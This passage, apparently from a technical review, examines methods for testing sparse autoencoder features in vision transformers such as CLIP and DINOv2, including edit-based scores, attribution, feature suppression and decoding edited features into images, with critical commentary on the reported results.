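Each $\delta$ is 1 if the set switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays as it was. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

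The minus sign is there because the features for a removed attribute should switch off, which makes $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ negative. Each $\delta$ is "after" minus "before", so the average $\delta$ is the share of edited images on which the set is active minus the same share for the originals. Here is an invented example.

| Features matched to | Active on originals | Active on edited images | Change |
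|---|---|---|---|
| The added attribute | 10% | 50% | $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.4$ |
| The removed attribute | 80% | 20% | $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.6$ |

The score is $0.4 - (-0.6) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$. The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added and $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0. Scores on the two collections are therefore not directly comparable.

The score reflects only the net change. In the example, the 0.4 could mean the set switched on in 40% of pairs and never switched off, or switched on in 50% and off in 10%. The second set is less reliable but gets the same score.

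Because the score uses binarised activations, a feature whose activation falls from 8 to 0.5 when its object disappears counts as unchanged. Removals are a harder test for sets of several features, because every feature in the set must become inactive. If each of three features became inactive in 80% of pairs, independently of the others, all three would be inactive in 51% of pairs.

TAPAScore cannot distinguish an object from its parts. When Flux2 removes a car, it also removes the wheels, so a wheel feature that fires on every car would pass the test for "car". The test does rule out features that respond to the surroundings, as long as the edit leaves them in place.

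A high score could also come from features that switch whenever anything in the image changes. Klotz and colleagues therefore computed how often the sets for untouched attributes switched in either direction. The average was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB. They consider these rates low, and the rates do rule out matched features flipping at random on most edits. But on synCUB, about one untouched attribute in five still changed state. Some of this is expected, because attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may share a feature for yellow.

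The editing model itself may cause another part of it. Flux2 redraws the picture, and the F1 of the classifiers used for checking fell from 0.58 on original images to 0.42 on edited ones for birds, and from 0.63 to 0.42 for everyday scenes. Running Flux2 with an instruction to change nothing would show how many features switch from redrawing alone.

### Where edited images and labels agree

TAPAScore and the matching score both separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Among trained autoencoders, how well the two scores agreed depended on the type of autoencoder and the image collection. The table shows TAPAScore for CLIP as the dictionary grows from 128 to 4,096 features, using greedily chosen sets of up to three features.

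| Type | On synCUB | On synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Closely follows the matching score | Falls at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | Closely follows the matching score | Rises to 2,048 features, then levels off, but is lower overall than the other types |
| TopK | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls at large sizes |
| JumpReLU | Fluctuates around a stable level | Falls only at 4,096 |

The conflict is clearest for TopK on birds, where the matching score kept improving up to 2,048 features while the matched features responded less and less to the edits. On COCO, matching scores also held steady or improved at sizes where TAPAScore fell for three of the four types.

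Klotz and colleagues also correlated the two scores across all combinations of autoencoder type and dictionary size. On synCUB the correlation was positive for every matching rule, and highest for greedy sets chosen with $F_{0.5}$. On synCOCO it was near zero for greedy sets and negative for single features. So on everyday scenes, the matching score would not have been a good way to choose the autoencoder whose features respond best to edits.

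These correlations compare autoencoders. Someone localising a concept usually has one autoencoder and wants to know whether the concepts with high matching scores are the ones whose features respond to edits. A correlation across attributes within each autoencoder would measure this, and it could be high even where the correlation between autoencoders is zero.

Klotz and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries can make features less interpretable. They may be right, but poor feature selection would produce the same pattern. Larger dictionaries contain more features that match a concept by chance, and these would not respond to edits. The right feature might still be in the dictionary, ranked just below a chance match. Checking the matches on held-out images would help distinguish these explanations.

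The decline was also milder with DINOv2. BatchTopK stayed fairly stable on birds, and Matryoshka reached its highest TAPAScore with its largest dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues suggest the choice of network matters, but they used a large CLIP model and a small DINOv2 model, so the difference could come from size or training. They recommend a moderate dictionary size, but this advice and the best sizes for the matching score may not carry over to autoencoders trained on far more images.

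Greedy binary matching, which matches features by whether they fire, had a higher TAPAScore than the alternative that uses activation size at nearly every dictionary size on both collections. This supports the binary method, though TAPAScore may favour it for the same reason the matching score does.

### Which patches make a feature fire

Editing an image shows whether a feature depends on an object, but the autoencoders in that test take the CLS token as input, so they don't produce a map of the image. For patch features, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* uses attribution to investigate which parts of the image cause the activation. The method starts from a feature's activation on one patch and traces it back through the encoder and the transformer, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to their contribution. Every patch gets a score, including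 patches on which the feature does not fire.

The results can differ greatly from the activation map. One CLIP feature, which the researchers call "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of floor in the background. Attribution instead highlighted spilled pills elsewhere, and in the examples the feature fired only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths but fired only when the eyes and nose of a roaring face were also present.

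Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers tested them by changing the image. In an insertion test, they added patches of the original to a blank image, most important first, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. At every layer tested, it recovered faster when they ranked patches by attribution rather than by the feature's own activation. The advantage was modest for features that fire on their object and larger overall. Of the four attribution methods they compared, one designed for transformers' attention layers did best.

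The insertion test is good evidence that activation maps can leave out what drives a feature. Its weakness is that a blank image with a few patches on it resembles nothing in the training data. A feature may need ordinary surroundings to fire even if they aren't part of its meaning, and the test can't tell whether they are. The cause of one activation also doesn't establish what the feature represents in general. If a net makes a fish feature fire in one photograph, the net is a cause there, but other photographs are needed to check whether the feature also fires for fish without nets.

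The researchers also estimated how common displaced features are. They inspected 100 features at each layer and counted those that fired most strongly on patches other than the ones that caused the activation. Such features were rare before layer 9, and all of them fired only on the CLS token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the features included abstract ones such as "three" and "knight in armour". This is the nearest available figure for how often mask scores might reject a good feature because it fires in the wrong place. The estimate is rough because the judgements were subjective and the researchers took the first 100 features of a Matryoshka autoencoder, which tend to be the most general.

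### Changing only one feature

To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers change the feature's activation and let the remaining layers run. They can do this by encoding a vector $x$, changing feature $k$, decoding, and passing the result on. But the decoder never reproduces $x$ exactly, so the network's output may change for reasons unrelated to feature $k$. If an autoencoder reproduces 70% of the variance, for example, passing on its output discards the other 30% even when no feature has been changed.

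Stevens and colleagues avoid this by computing the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat x$ from the unedited code and adding it back after the edit. If $\hat x'$ is the reconstruction from the edited code, the vector they pass on is

$$x' = e + \hat x' = x + (\hat x' - \hat x) .$$

The decoder is linear apart from its constant term, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. With $f_k$ for the original activation, $f_k'$ for the edited one and $d_k$ for the decoder direction, this leaves

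$$x' = x + (f_k' - f_k)\, d_k .$$

The edit changes $x$ only along one direction. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *From Activation to Intervention*, with $f_k' = \gamma f_k$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, $\gamma = 1$ returns the original vector, and $\gamma = 2$ doubles the activation.

Adding the error $e$ back can make the removal of a concept incomplete, because $e$ may contain some information about the concept that the autoencoder failed to capture.

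### Suppressing features in DINOv2 and CLIP

Stevens and colleagues suppressed features in DINOv2 and examined how this changed the labels that a simple classifier assigned to each image patch. The classifier was trained on ADE20K and uses the final layer, while the features were suppressed one layer earlier. In a beach scene, suppressing a sand feature on all patches changed the sandy area's labels to "earth, ground" and "water", with little effect on the rest of the image. Suppressing a painting feature or a toilet feature likewise removed those objects from the predictions. When they suppressed a bed feature, the classifier labelled the bedspread as a table, and suppressing a car feature also removed a van from the predictions.

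One test in CLIP used a classifier for the 200 bird species in CUB. Suppressing a feature for blue feathers changed the prediction for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a yellow-feather feature changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to grey kingbird, and suppressing the feature for a Canada warbler's black necklace changed the prediction to Wilson's warbler.

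The bird results are persuasive because the wrong answers are specific. Random damage to the activations could change a prediction, but it would seldom change it to a species that lacks just the suppressed trait. Still, these are individual examples, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often suppression works or how often it disturbs other predictions.

The lack of side effects in the beach scene is also unsurprising if the feature fires only on sand. Setting an activation to zero changes nothing on patches where it was already zero, so the edit could affect the sky and the trees only through the final layer's attention, and should change them little. A mask score can directly test whether the feature fires only on sand.

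Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured the effects over whole test sets. They studied cases where CLIP relies on a misleading association. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour is associated with gender. In Waterbirds, photographs of birds are artificially pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background interferes with telling waterbirds from landbirds. For blond hair or a background, they selected the features whose difference of means exceeded a threshold chosen on validation images, then set those features to zero at one layer.

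The images fall into four groups, such as waterbirds on land. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where CLIP does worst. The table shows the best layer for each collection.

| Collection and layer | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, layer 7 | 92.78% → 93.61% | 77.78% → 81.11% |
| Waterbirds, layer 2 | 68.81% → 71.95% | 22.43% → 24.61% |

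Both measures rose, so removing the features did not harm the rest of the task. Suppressing CLIP's own units, chosen in the same way, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA at only one layer, to 78.89%, and never changed it on Waterbirds. The improvements are small, however. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, in which the gain would be six more photographs classified correctly. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy did not improve at seven of the twelve layers, and picking the best layer makes the result look better than it would at a layer fixed in advance.

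After the suppression, CLIP still failed on three quarters of the worst group in Waterbirds. The suppressed features may still have had something to do with backgrounds. Suppose five features respond to water and the threshold selects only three. The later layers can still detect water from the other two, or from the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. So a suppression test is fairly strong evidence for a feature if it changes the expected output, but only weak evidence against it if nothing changes.

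Worst-group accuracy rose much further, to 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, when Joseph and colleagues let the edit lower accuracy by up to 4% on the other groups, which it was not meant to affect.

They had more success with typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object and CLIP reads the word instead of recognising the object. They found features that respond to such writing and suppressed 495 of the 49,152 in the dictionary. Accuracy on three test collections rose from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. The result supports the set of features as a whole but is only weak evidence about any one of the 495.

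Researchers can also amplify features. Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a very high value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten. They found that 1,322 of 12,000 features in layer 11 scored above 0.1. A feature for dragons moved nearly all the probability to the word "dragon".

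As they point out, the score doesn't measure whether the words are related. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5, while one that promotes ten words for aircraft would score only 0.1. A meaningful feature may also score low because the vocabulary lacks a word for it, because it works only together with other features, or because the extreme value pushes the activations outside the range the network can handle.

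### Turning an edited feature back into a picture

A change in a prediction shows that a feature matters, but not which visual property it represents. To make this property visible, Gu and colleagues change a feature in the patch vectors, run the transformer's last layer, and use a separate network to decode the resulting patch vectors into an image. They change only the smallest group of patches that holds at least 80% of the feature's activation, with a minimum of four patches, to keep the edit local.

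Gu and colleagues give the example of a feature for birds with pale tail feathers. Comparing the images that activate it most with images that barely activate it shows that it could respond to several things, such as the tail's pose, its prominence, or a bird in flight. When they raised the activation, the tail in the decoded image turned brighter and whiter, which suggests that the feature responds to the colour.

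They tested the value of such pictures with a prediction task. For each of 1,000 features, they collected five pairs of similar photographs, where one photograph in each pair activates the feature much more than the other. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was given some evidence about the feature and had to pick the photograph that activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and for ImageNet.

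| Evidence about the feature | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

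For birds with DINOv3, adding low-activation images raised accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%, and adding the edited images raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the edited images lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2% with DINOv3 and raised it by only 0.4 points with SigLIP 2. The edited images also helped on the other two collections, of birds and cars. Overall, adding them to the top and low-activation images improved accuracy in seven of eight settings.

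Most of the benefit came from unedited images. Adding some low-activation images is therefore a sensible first step for anyone who inspects features by their top images, and it takes far less work than editing pictures. The further gain from edited pictures is small, about one or two points on birds and cars, but it is consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. A control with pictures edited along an unrelated feature would make the result more convincing, since extra pictures of any kind might help the model.

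The gain did not carry over to names either. In a smaller test with 200 features, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a one-sentence description from the evidence and then answered from the description alone. Accuracy was 67.3% with top and low-activation images and 67.1% with edited pictures added. One sentence may be too short to include the extra information from the edited pictures.

A decoded picture can also mislead, because the decoder may not render the edit faithfully. Gu and colleagues checked this by encoding each edited picture again and measuring the feature's activation. For patch features, the activation had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. It is therefore safer to look for a change that recurs across several images than to trust a single edited picture.

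### Tracing an image-level feature to patch features

The same study connects features of the CLS token to features of the patches. For a CLS feature with activation $y$, Gu and colleagues compute the gradient $g_p$ of $y$ with respect to each patch vector $p$ one layer earlier. It gives the direction in which a small change to the patch would raise $y$ fastest. If patch feature $k$ has activation $z_{p,k}$ and decoder direction $w_k$, its importance for the CLS feature is

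$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \big| z_{p,k}\; g_p^{\top} w_k \big| ,$$

summed over the patches with the largest gradients. A patch feature ranks high if it is active in this image and if changing it would affect $y$. Both parts are needed. When the researchers ranked by the gradient term alone and kept the top 128 features, 96% of them were inactive on the selected patches.

Interventions support the ranking of patch features. Changing the highest-ranked features altered the CLS feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active features and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked. Part of this gap arises because the top features have larger activations and so receive larger edits. Relative to edit size, their effect was still about ten times that of the random features.

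The same patch feature ranked first for all three CLS features that Gu and colleagues break down in detail. They identify it as an Elsewhere feature, like those that Fel and colleagues found firing around objects in DINOv2. The interventions suggest that CLS features depend on it, even though it overlaps poorly with objects.

In the same study, the researchers also compared changes along the 256 top-ranked patch features with changes of equal size directly along the gradient. The gradient edit raised the CLS feature by 342.5 inside the network, but in the decoded and re-encoded picture the feature had fallen by 18.5. The patch-feature edit raised it by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 in the picture. A large effect inside the network can therefore come from activations that correspond to no realistic image, in which case it is little evidence of what the feature does on photographs.
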